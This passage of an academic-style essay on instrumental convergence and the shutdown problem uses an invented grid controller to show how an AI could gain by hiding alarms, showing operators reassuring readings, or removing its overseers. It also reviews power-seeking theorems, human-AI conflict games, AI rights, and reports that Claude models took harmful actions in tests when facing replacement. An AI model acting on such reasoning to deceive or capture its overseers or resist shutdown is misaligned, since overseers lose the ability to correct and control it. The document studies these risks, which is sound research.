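The invented grid controller can illustrate the fifth premise with numbers. Suppose it scores 100 points for an uninterrupted evening, the operators suspend it with probability 0.2, and a suspension lowers its score by 60 points. If it complies, its expected score is 88. It could instead quietly lower the chance of a suspension, or try to remove the operators altogether.

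| Invented option | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 − 0.2 × 60 | 88 |
| Spend 5 to cut the chance of suspension to 0.05 | 100 − 0.05 × 60 − 5 | 92 |
| Spend 5 on removing the operators, with a 10% chance of losing everything | 0.9 × 100 − 5 | 85 |

In general, if an interruption costs L, lowering its probability from p to p′ is worthwhile when

(p − p′) × L > the price of doing so.

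The quiet option saves 0.15 × 60, or 9 points, and gives up 5. Removal would save the whole expected loss of 12 points, but it carries a risk of losing everything, which alone subtracts 10.

Small changes to the invented figures reverse the ranking. If the operators suspended the controller only one evening in twenty, it would lose 3 points on average, so no precaution that used up 5 points could leave it better off. The quiet option also scores well partly because its risk of discovery in the table is zero. With a 5% risk that the operators notice and shut the controller down for good, that option is worth about 87, slightly less than complying. Removal becomes better than complying once its risk of total failure drops below 7%, and better than the quiet option below 3%.

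In every version, the controller would do better with fewer suspensions, but how it responds to that incentive depends on what it would gain or lose from each option. Compliance that depends on this comparison can end when the gains or losses change. Bostrom describes an agent that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation produces more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying people, the same goal leads it to do so.

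### Clark's four responses

Clark's *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, sorts what a system with a settled goal might do about an override into four responses.

- It can comply, accepting the risk of interruption and carrying on with its task.
- It can become indispensable, so that people hesitate to suspend it. This takes effort, and people may build a substitute.
- It can influence the overseers, so that they have fewer reasons to intervene. This is slow, and they may find out.
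- It can remove the overseers or disable their override. A failed attempt is the surest way to provoke the shutdown it was meant to prevent.

Clark compares each response with complying. In slightly simplified notation:

gain = s × Δ − c − r × (D − d).

Here s is the chance that the response works, Δ is how much expected loss it then prevents, and c is the number of points deducted for making it. r is the chance that the response provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and D is the loss in that case. d is the expected loss from interruptions if the system complies, which is 12 for the invented controller. The quiet option gains 1 × 9 − 5 − 0, or 4 points. Removal gains 0.9 × 12 − 5 − 0.1 × (100 − 12), or −3 points. These results equal the other two totals in the table minus 88.

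Under the formula, people can make removal unattractive by detecting attempts early, responding severely, and remaining necessary to the system. If removing people also meant losing everyone who repairs the lines, and an uninterrupted evening then earned only 80 points, even a removal that used no resources and was certain to succeed would leave the controller with fewer points than complying. Dependence protects the population that keeps a system running more than the few people who oversee it, since the controller would lose no repairs by locking twenty operators out of their accounts. Clark also expects dependence to weaken as systems become more capable, and a severe response can't deter a system that rates its success as nearly certain.

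A successful response changes the next calculation. After the quiet option has worked, the invented controller loses only 3 points on average to suspensions, so removal, which takes 5 points, would leave it worse off even if it were certain to succeed. Clark points out that the incentive for removal is weakest where the system has already made an override less likely, but he warns that influence can also make overseers less watchful, so that removal takes fewer points and carries less risk. If removal took only 1 point and carried no risk, the controller would gain from it. Clark's formula covers a single decision, so it cannot represent a strategy of influence followed by removal, or overseers who change their behaviour in anticipation.

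Clark checks his list against human organisations. Employees, companies and government contractors all answer to someone who can stop them. They almost never remove that person by force, but they do lobby regulators, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace. The comparison is useful because anyone can observe this behaviour, and it suggests looking for quiet influence before open resistance. It doesn't show how strong the tendency would be in an AI system, since laws, rivals and personal values also restrain people.

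A system's influence over its overseers can be benign. The invented operators might suspend the controller less often because a year of accurate records shows that it works well, or because it has been hiding alarms from them. Either way, the chance of suspension falls to 0.05 and the score in the table is the same. Clark calls the first case trust and the second capture. Operators who trust the controller have an accurate view and could still intervene, while captured operators still have the button but no longer know when to press it. He adds that the two cases may look identical to the operators.

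### When the objective is human welfare

A system whose objective is human welfare can still treat people as obstacles. Clark accepts that a goal requiring people to exist and live well rules out destroying them, because the system could not then achieve it. But "Minimise human suffering" gives no such protection, since a world without people contains no suffering. Even a correct welfare goal requires only that people do well, which they can do without being in charge. A system with that goal could lower the chance that anyone uses the override, because doing so may harm nobody.

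Suppose the invented controller's objective is the welfare of the city's residents instead of the load. The operators sometimes suspend it for reasons largely unrelated to welfare, such as fear of a lawsuit or pressure before an election, and the suspensions cause outages. The controller can prevent those outages without disabling the suspend button, by showing the operators only reassuring readings. Residents under this paternalist system may be warm, well lit and content, but if its definition of their welfare ever differs from theirs, nobody will be able to correct it. Clark compares this outcome to the mild, protective government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

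Clark argues that a welfare objective gives very little weight to the harm of deceiving the operators, because the few people who hold the override are a tiny part of the population whose welfare the system adds up. If the invented city has 20 operators and a million residents, ruining the operators' lives completely would lower total welfare by at most 20 parts in a million. On his simplest assumptions, the harm can deter the system only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the gain from manipulating them, measured as a share of the goal. The quiet option gained 4 points out of 100, so the city would need at least 40,000 operators. For humanity as a whole, Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or roughly 2.5 per million.

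Those assumptions treat the controller's 100 points as equal to the entire welfare of the population, which is absurd for a power grid. Suppose instead that the controller contributes only one ten-thousandth of the city's welfare. The operators' combined welfare is then worth 20 points, and deceiving them no longer raises total welfare if it destroys more than a fifth of it. The incentive to deceive is therefore most worrying in a system on which a large population depends heavily. Even without this arithmetic, a welfare goal does not by itself forbid quietly managing the override.

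It does need a particular view of welfare. The claim holds if welfare is only a matter of how life feels, because a skilful deception may leave everyone's experience unchanged. It can also hold if manipulation counts as a loss, but only for the people the system manipulates. Clark accepts that it fails on several other theories:

- The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment among the things that make a life go well. On that view, disabling the override in practice harms all million residents, and it no longer matters how few operators there are. The same is true if freedom means not living under anyone's arbitrary power, as Philip Pettit argues, or if welfare means getting what one prefers and the residents prefer honest oversight.
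- Some theories treat autonomy as a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. Manipulating a single operator would then violate the goal.
- Others give extra weight to whoever is worst off, so that serious harm to one operator could outweigh a small gain for everybody else.

A designer could in principle build any of these into an objective. Clark doubts that training would preserve them, because in practice objectives use whatever measure of welfare someone has managed to devise, and a resident's control over the systems that govern her is much harder to measure than whether her lights are on.

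## What the theorems on power and shutdown prove

Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range of final goals", but proving anything about that range requires deciding which goals it includes and how much weight to give each one. Theorists have decided this differently, which explains much of their disagreement about whether a system would avoid shutdown.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In this model, the world has a finite number of possible states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, and a reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward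 one step later worth γ times as much.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other takes it to a hub, from which it can move to any of three end states and stay there. The agent is patient, so only its final state matters. If the rewards for shutdown and the three other end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. The best one therefore lies beyond the hub three times in four, and in those cases an optimal agent avoids shutdown. It does so without any wish to survive, because most of the end states lie beyond the hub.

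Turner and colleagues proved their result by counting, so they didn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and an ending beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. They proved that similar counts hold in any environment with a certain symmetry, where relabelling some states turns all the futures open to the agent after one action into futures open to it after the other. Whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements then favour the action with more futures as favour the action with fewer. This is the sense in which "most reward functions" favour keeping options open. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner stresses that the tendency comes from these symmetries and not from attributing human motives to machines.

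They also defined power. A state has more power if an optimal agent starting there can do well under many different reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets that reward no matter what it does next. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the toy example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5 and the hub has 0.75.

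An agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Having such power does not mean having power over anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Most reward functions and most trained systems

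Engineers choose reward functions deliberately rather than at random. If the designers of the toy agent give shutdown a reward of 10 and every other ending less, an optimal agent shuts down, even though the 18 rearrangements of those rewards would have sent it to the hub.

Thorstad, a philosopher, illustrates this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he swapped the values he places on the two outcomes, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to rearrange those values so that he commits a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because his actual values weren't assigned at random.

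The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the count as a probability. But it relies on a comparison with a person whose upbringing went well, and the two sides partly disagree about whether training works as well for an AI system. Training does make some goals more likely than others. In CoinRun, for example, it favoured "go right" over "get the coin".

The count also depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the toy case, suppose the shutdown action led to a second hub with nine ways of counting sheep. There would then be twelve endings, nine of them in Dreamland, and most reward functions would favour going there. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem must either accept this result, which would give designers an easy way to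 make agents harmless, or say that a sophisticated agent would see the nine states as much the same. In the second case, counting states is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

A system that is off does have fewer ways to affect the world, but the world still has many possible futures after the shutdown. If the operators suspend the grid controller in the invented example, they may keep the load under 900 megawatts by hand, or the whole grid may fail. An objective about load ranks these outcomes differently, so a model with only one shutdown state omits differences that affect how well the objective is met.

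The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and, as Turner himself has argued, need not aim at reward.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to make the result more applicable to trained systems. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and represent this goal as a reward function. They then consider all training-compatible goals, meaning reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both training-compatible because the coin was always at that end during training.

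The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead only to states it never visited in training. Training supplied no evidence about any of these states, so their rewards can change without making the goal fit the training any worse. In particular, two of these states can swap rewards.

In an invented example, a training-compatible goal gives an agent 50 points for shutdown and 2 points for each step it spends in another new state, where it can remain. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With γ = 0.9, a reward repeated at every step is worth ten times a single one, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Shutdown is therefore worth 50 and staying is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 2 and staying worth 500, so the agent avoids shutdown, even though both goals fit the training equally well.

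If the agent is patient enough and there are n states it could keep returning to, each compatible goal that leads it to accept shutdown thus has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. The share of compatible goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1), which means at least half if n is 1 and at least 90% if n is 9.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. One is that rewards are never negative, so an agent never has a reason to stop in order to avoid losing points. Another is that nothing the agent does in the new state can take it back to a state from its training. This second assumption would probably not hold for the invented controller. If it ignored its first suspension and went back to managing ordinary evenings, it would be in familiar states again, where training does constrain its goal.

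The most disputed assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares the new state to finding somebody's unattended albino snake. If training worked that way, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to favour taking the albino as walking away. Thorstad replies that leading models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A system might similarly learn from other requests that it should honour a request to shut down.

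This is a good reason not to read n/(n + 1) as a forecast, but it doesn't establish that a system will generalise as its designers hope. Thorstad accepts that performance in unfamiliar situations is imperfect, and he welcomes the proposal to include many shutdown requests in training. The swap shows that training cannot shape a preference about shutdown if nothing in it bears on shutdown, and including these requests would address that problem.

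### Preventing, leaving or pressing

In both models, the agent chooses whether to shut down, and no person takes part. The philosopher Elliott Thornley added a shutdown button in a 2024 paper, which Thorstad analyses in detail. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Suppose the invented grid controller scores 100 points for an uninterrupted evening and 40 if someone suspends it.

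| Invented option | Chance of suspension | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 5% | 97 |
| Leave | 20% | 88 |
| Press | 100% | 40 |

Thornley proved that an agent will reliably choose to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button is unpressed, and will reliably choose to press it if it prefers the other outcome. Designers want an agent that does neither. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, and Thornley's own design proposal makes use of this exception.

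The proof doesn't require the agent to maximise points. It requires six weaker assumptions, five of which are fairly standard in decision theory:

- The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes more.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
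- It plans by working out what it would choose later and reasoning backwards from there.

The sixth assumption is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button itself, only about what happens afterward, so the table includes no penalty for preventing shutdown. The theorem establishes the direction of the agent's preference, but when preventing shutdown carries a penalty, as in the earlier calculation, the agent may still do better by complying.

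Thorstad's main reply is that nobody in the model asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. He therefore adds an earlier step in which people may request a shutdown, and argues that a request can change both what the agent believes and which outcomes it prefers.

For example, suppose the invented controller's objective also counts a citywide disaster as −10,000 points, and the controller estimates the chance of one at 1 in 1,000 if it carries on. Carrying on is then worth about 90 points, compared with 40 for a suspension. If a request from the operators raises that estimate to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth about −1 point, and the controller prefers to stop. Thornley's theorem still holds, but it now implies that the controller will press the button itself.

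The change in preference doesn't depend on danger. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may rank "they asked and I stopped" above "they asked and I carried on", even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent is not indifferent to tampering after a request, so Thornley's sixth assumption doesn't hold for it.

Both parts of the reply require the agent's objective to include something, either the harm people are warning about or respect for the request itself. If the controller's objective contains only the load, a request can at most give it information about the load. A request will also have little effect if the system treats its own assessment of the situation as more reliable than that of the people making the request. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders could restore the argument by assuming agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned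 with them, but says they would have to defend this assumption. That seems right as a reply to claims about competent agents in general. The argument about fixed objectives is narrower, because it already assumes that a request gives the system no information about its task.

The reply also works better for what an agent does after a request than for what it does before one. An agent that would obey a request but would rather carry on has a reason to keep people from making it, for instance by showing them reassuring readings. An agent that treats requests as useful warnings has no such reason, since it would want to hear them.

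Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, and he doubts that an agent would cause one after an emphatic warning. "My dog does not always do what I want," he writes, "but he will not eat me." A controller that ignored its operators night after night would be far less serious than an existential catastrophe, but it would still leave the city without an override.

### Random desires and survival

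Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the instrumental convergence thesis by assuming that nobody knows anything about what a superintelligent agent wants. It assigns every way the world could turn out a random number for how well that outcome satisfies the agent's desires. The numbers are independent, have the same average and are equally likely to be above or below it. Gallow accepts the assumption of ignorance for the sake of argument, but notes that training a system for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.

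He then proves that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. Some tendencies do appear once there are more than two acts or a series of decisions:

- Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.
- In many simple decisions, she is biased towards keeping her current desires.
- She is biased towards acts that allow her more choices later.

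Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He warns that the biases he does find can be slight. In one example, Sia chooses among three acts that leave different amounts to chance, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This result and Turner and colleagues' can both be true, as the toy case shows. The case has four complete plans: shut down, or go to the hub and then to one of the three end states. Each plan beats any other half the time, as Gallow proved. But three of the four start by going to the hub, so the best plan starts that way three times in four.

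A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's paper made this point more generally, saying that two particular plans can be equally likely to win even though nearly all the best plans begin by improving the agent's technology. In the same exchange, Gallow said that there are more plans that begin this way but that they are also somewhat less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would prevail in the commenter's example.

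An action can leave more choices open and still make survival less likely. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, Sia will tend to choose it at the first step if her desires are random. The example is contrived, but it shows that a theorem about options supports a conclusion about survival only if shutdown closes off the most options, as it does in the toy case.

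Gallow accepts that, because of the bias towards keeping desires, Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this kind of bias in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has by abandoning a goal, so it isn't irrational in that sense. If they are right, rationality alone wouldn't lead a system to resist engineers who change its objective, although training might still produce a system that does.

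### Resources and the strength of the incentive

People can also be in a system's way because they use resources that it could use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this with a universe divided into regions. The agent can act in each region, and its actions may consume or produce resources. Its score is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region.

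Suppose the agent places no value on what happens in a region where people live. If it can gain more resources there than it spends, and these allow it to score higher elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it scores points for 1s in the regions it values. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't value. In a region it does value, it leaves at most one 0 and turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them.

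Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. The agent is close to omniscient, its actions in one region affect other regions only through resources, and the model can represent the agent's own destruction only crudely. The agent will trade with people as long as it gains more resources by trade than by force. The claim that a powerful AI would strip the Earth of resources therefore depends on estimates of what it would gain and use up by doing so, which the theorem doesn't provide.

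One version of the theorem covers an agent whose score also depends on what happens in the people's region. If events there can change its score by at most Δ points, the agent still extracts resources whenever doing so adds more than Δ points elsewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for smaller gains. For example, the invented controller would leave the steelworks connected if disconnecting it gained 3 points but lost the 5 points its objective gave for keeping it open.

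Several critics in effect claim that Δ could be large. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to people living elsewhere. Neither comparison shows how much weight a trained system would give to people.

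In the toy case with the hub, the best ending lies beyond the hub three times in four, but this figure doesn't measure how much better that ending is. The size of the incentive matters if the agent must give up some reward to reach the hub, perhaps because an operator is guarding the way. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent must give up 0.25, going there is worthwhile only about half the time. If it must give up 0.5, this falls to about 27%.

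The theorems therefore support the claim that more of a system's possible goals favour avoiding shutdown than accepting it, provided that the system has a lasting goal, shutdown closes off more of what it could achieve than carrying on does, and avoiding shutdown takes little effort. None of the proofs measures how strong this incentive is in a trained system. Clark calls it an open empirical question whether today's leading systems even represent shutdown as a loss.

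## When each side sees the other as a threat

The calculations so far have mostly treated people's behaviour as fixed. The invented grid controller calculated the best plan for a suspension rate of one evening in five. But real operators would react to the controller. If they suspected it was about to lock their accounts, they would probably suspend it that afternoon.

An obstacle lowers a system's expected success, and the system can simply plan around it. A threat is a party that the system expects to act against its objective, and whose behaviour depends on what that party expects the system to do. Suppose a technician resets the invented city's district switches every Monday. He is an obstacle to the controller, which needs only his timetable. An operator who will press "suspend" if she thinks the controller is about to resist is a threat, and to deal with her the controller has to predict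 what she predicts about it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the term "strategic reasoning" for this ability to build other agents' decisions into one's own plans. People can regard a system as a threat in the same sense. (Military software that labels someone a threat does something simpler, since it only classifies a target.)

### How fear can produce conflict

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes a model by Saklakov in which an AI faces a chance p of shutdown at every step. It can accept this risk, or pay a one-off price C to escape human control for good. If it earns r points per step, shutdown is permanent and the discount factor is γ, the two choices are worth:

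- comply: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))
- confront: r / (1 − γ) − C

Suppose the invented controller earns 1 point an evening, γ is 0.99, and it would lose 30 points by permanently locking out the operators.

| Invented chance of permanent shutdown each evening | Comply | Confront |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 70 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 70 |

At first, the controller does better by complying with its operators. Then the operators hear that controllers of this kind might lock people out, and they become ten times more willing to shut it down. The controller now does better by confronting them, so their caution has caused the behaviour they feared. A commentary at the Institute for Law & AI describes the same cycle, in which an AI's reasons to resist strengthen people's reasons to turn it off.

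Caution doesn't always have this effect. If the operators shut the controller down only after catching it tampering with their accounts, it can avoid shutdown by behaving well, so their vigilance deters tampering. The spiral starts when behaving well doesn't make shutdown less likely.

Potapov suggests that a capable AI might have a third choice, which is to cooperate with people while it builds an industrial base in space and gradually stops depending on them. Fighting early would cut it off from the factories it still needed. He grants that people might be unable to credibly promise continued cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to show that it wouldn't exploit a chance to take over. Even if the plan worked and avoided a fight, people would still lose the ability to override the AI.

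### A game with two ways to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this mutual fear as a two-player game between "humans" and "AIs". The AIs can reason strategically and have goals that differ at least partly from people's. They are moderately powerful, so they might escape human control but might also lose a fight. Each side can attack or ignore the other. The attacker aims to disempower the other side permanently, because anything less would invite retaliation.

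In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. It also has the lowest combined payoff, 2,000, compared with 6,000 if both sides ignore each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

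Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs partly on current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company will want to replace a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it can get one whose goals overlap 80%. If the system resists, courts and police will back the company. Salib and Goldstein also assume that fighting destroys resources and that whoever strikes first gains an advantage.

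In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc responds to a related argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, objecting that conflicting goals don't by themselves lead to destruction. Nation states have long-term goals that conflict with many people's interests, but anyone who predicts that they will destroy humanity still has to explain how. The conflict game offers such an explanation, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack brought the attacker 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to leave the other alone, as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

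Their definition of a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. So in the table's peaceful outcome, people have stopped using their override on a system whose goals differ from theirs.

### Rights that change the payoffs

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help in this game, because they already expect people to delete them. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. This might raise the AIs' payoff from obeying to 1,500, compared with 1,000 from mutual attack. Humans might get 3,500 from putting the AIs to work, compared with 3,000 from ignoring them. With these payoffs, neither side would attack.

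This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack in the original game brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give up the 1,000 needed to satisfy the AIs and still keep more than 3,000. The right also takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so AIs would have reason to expect humans to repeal it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that both sides can gain from trade. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own goals. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because the courts might not survive an attack to hear the case. In their model, each trade brings each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

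Mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the new game, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. The level of suspicion at which a side does better by attacking depends on how much trade it expects. The figures below follow from the game's payoffs, assuming the other side either attacks at the start or never attacks.

| Expected trades | Value to each side | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
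|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

The prospect of a long relationship can thus outweigh a great deal of fear, but if trading is only slightly better than attacking, even slight suspicion is enough to end the relationship. Salib and Goldstein say that giving future trades less weight would generally just increase the number of trades required, but this is true only for small discounts. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. A 1 in 1,000 risk per trade that the relationship will end has the same effect.

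They expect law to help here even if it doesn't alter the payoffs, because granting these rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Such evidence comes from groups that had similar abilities and could keep offering each other something.

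### When one side is much stronger

A much stronger AI might have no reason to keep a bargain with humans. One commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a forum post introducing Goldstein's paper, compared people in this position to ants, whose survival among humans depends on much more than finding a way to negotiate. Goldstein excludes such cases from his analysis, and Salib and Goldstein limit theirs to moderately powerful systems.

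They argue, however, that people could remain useful trading partners even after AIs outperform them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she earns more by paying an accountant $300 and spending that half-hour on a client. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, but which is short of computer chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for the search.

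The example works because people don't need chips to live. If the AI were short of energy instead, feeding and housing its human workers would use up energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". So the safety of this arrangement would depend on which resource was scarce.

Property rights could also speed up the transfer of power, since an AI that earns and saves may eventually become rich enough to win a fight. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously, but argue that an AI's ability to win matters less than whether it would gain more from winning than from continuing to trade. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private.

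That reply addresses violence better than it addresses the loss of the override. If the hypothetical controller could own property and bought the city's power lines through fair contracts, the operators might lose the means or the legal authority to suspend it without any violence.

### Why bargains fail

Goldstein's separate paper applies a 1995 theory by the political scientist James Fearon, which tries to explain why wars happen even though a settlement could always give both sides more than fighting would. Suppose people and AIs dispute a stock of resources of size 1, people would win a fight with probability w, and fighting destroys a share d. People can then expect w(1 − d) from fighting, and AIs can expect (1 − w)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the full stock they could divide by settling. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both do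 better under any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

One explanation is private information. If each side believes that it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no split of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs:

- Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a fight.
- No earlier war between people and AIs exists to learn from.
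- Researchers understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions.
- Many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

Both sides might also bluff, which is easier when abilities are hard to measure.

The two sides may also fight because one doesn't trust the other to keep a bargain, especially when power is shifting. Suppose that people have an 80% chance of winning this year but only 30% next year, and that a fight destroys a fifth of the resources. People can expect 0.64 of the resources from fighting now. A lasting split of 0.7 for people and 0.3 for AIs would suit both sides better. But next year the AIs could expect 0.56 from fighting, and so would have reason to demand more. People who foresee this may attack while they are still ahead, and AIs that foresee the attack may strike first. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear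 reactor. He expects AI abilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which would make the problem worse.

An agreement about an off switch itself shifts power. An AI that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are people who give one up. Goldstein says that compromises that shift power in this way tend to be unusually difficult. This suggests settling the matter before a system that already has a conflicting objective is strong enough to negotiate.

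Even if fighting breaks out, both sides may want to limit it. Human enemies do this partly through shared conventions, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river, which work because each side has something similar to lose. But AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein's proposed remedies include giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, which would be a very large concession to make as a precaution.

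His other proposals are more practical. Better tests of AI abilities and more research into how the systems work would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on the growth of abilities, and on AIs improving other AIs, would reduce shifts in power. These measures would be useful even if AIs never bargained. Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another. In their article, he and Salib make no strong prediction about whether political rights would help.

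### What developers can promise

Private information would do less damage if AIs had a reason to disclose goals that conflict with their developers'. A developer could reward disclosure with, for example, computing time. Suppose a system expects 40 points from hiding its goal, and the developer offers a reward worth 60. The system then gains from disclosure only if it estimates that the chance of receiving the reward is above two-thirds. It has reason to doubt that it would be rewarded, because a developer who learns of a conflicting goal has a strong reason to retrain or replace the system. The reward could also attract false confessions, so the developer would need an independent way to check them.

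In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was safety, since some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

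*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic went further for that model. The company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and gave it a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. Anthropic made no such promise for other models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number it keeps running. Anthropic's documentation page *Model deprecations* repeats the general commitment to preserve weights.

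Preserving weights is a limited form of the right not to be deleted. Storage costs little, so the company has less reason to break this promise than a more generous one. But a more generous promise would give a system with a lasting objective more reason to accept shutdown. Storing the invented controller's weights, for example, would not help keep the city's load below 900 megawatts tonight. Storage could matter more to a system that valued its own existence or expected someone to run it again. Neither of Anthropic's statements reports a test of whether the commitments make models less likely to resist replacement.

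Present systems may also lack interests stable enough to bargain over. Anthropic acknowledges that the context, and how much a model trusts the company, can bias its answers in these interviews. If a different prompt produces a different preference, it is unclear what the company would be honouring. Salib and Goldstein design their rights for more powerful systems with lasting goals, and consider present systems weak enough to control. Their example is GPT-4, a model from 2023, which is weak evidence about newer agents. They do not settle how to count AIs as separate parties, but suggest that coordinated copies with identical goals would act as one.

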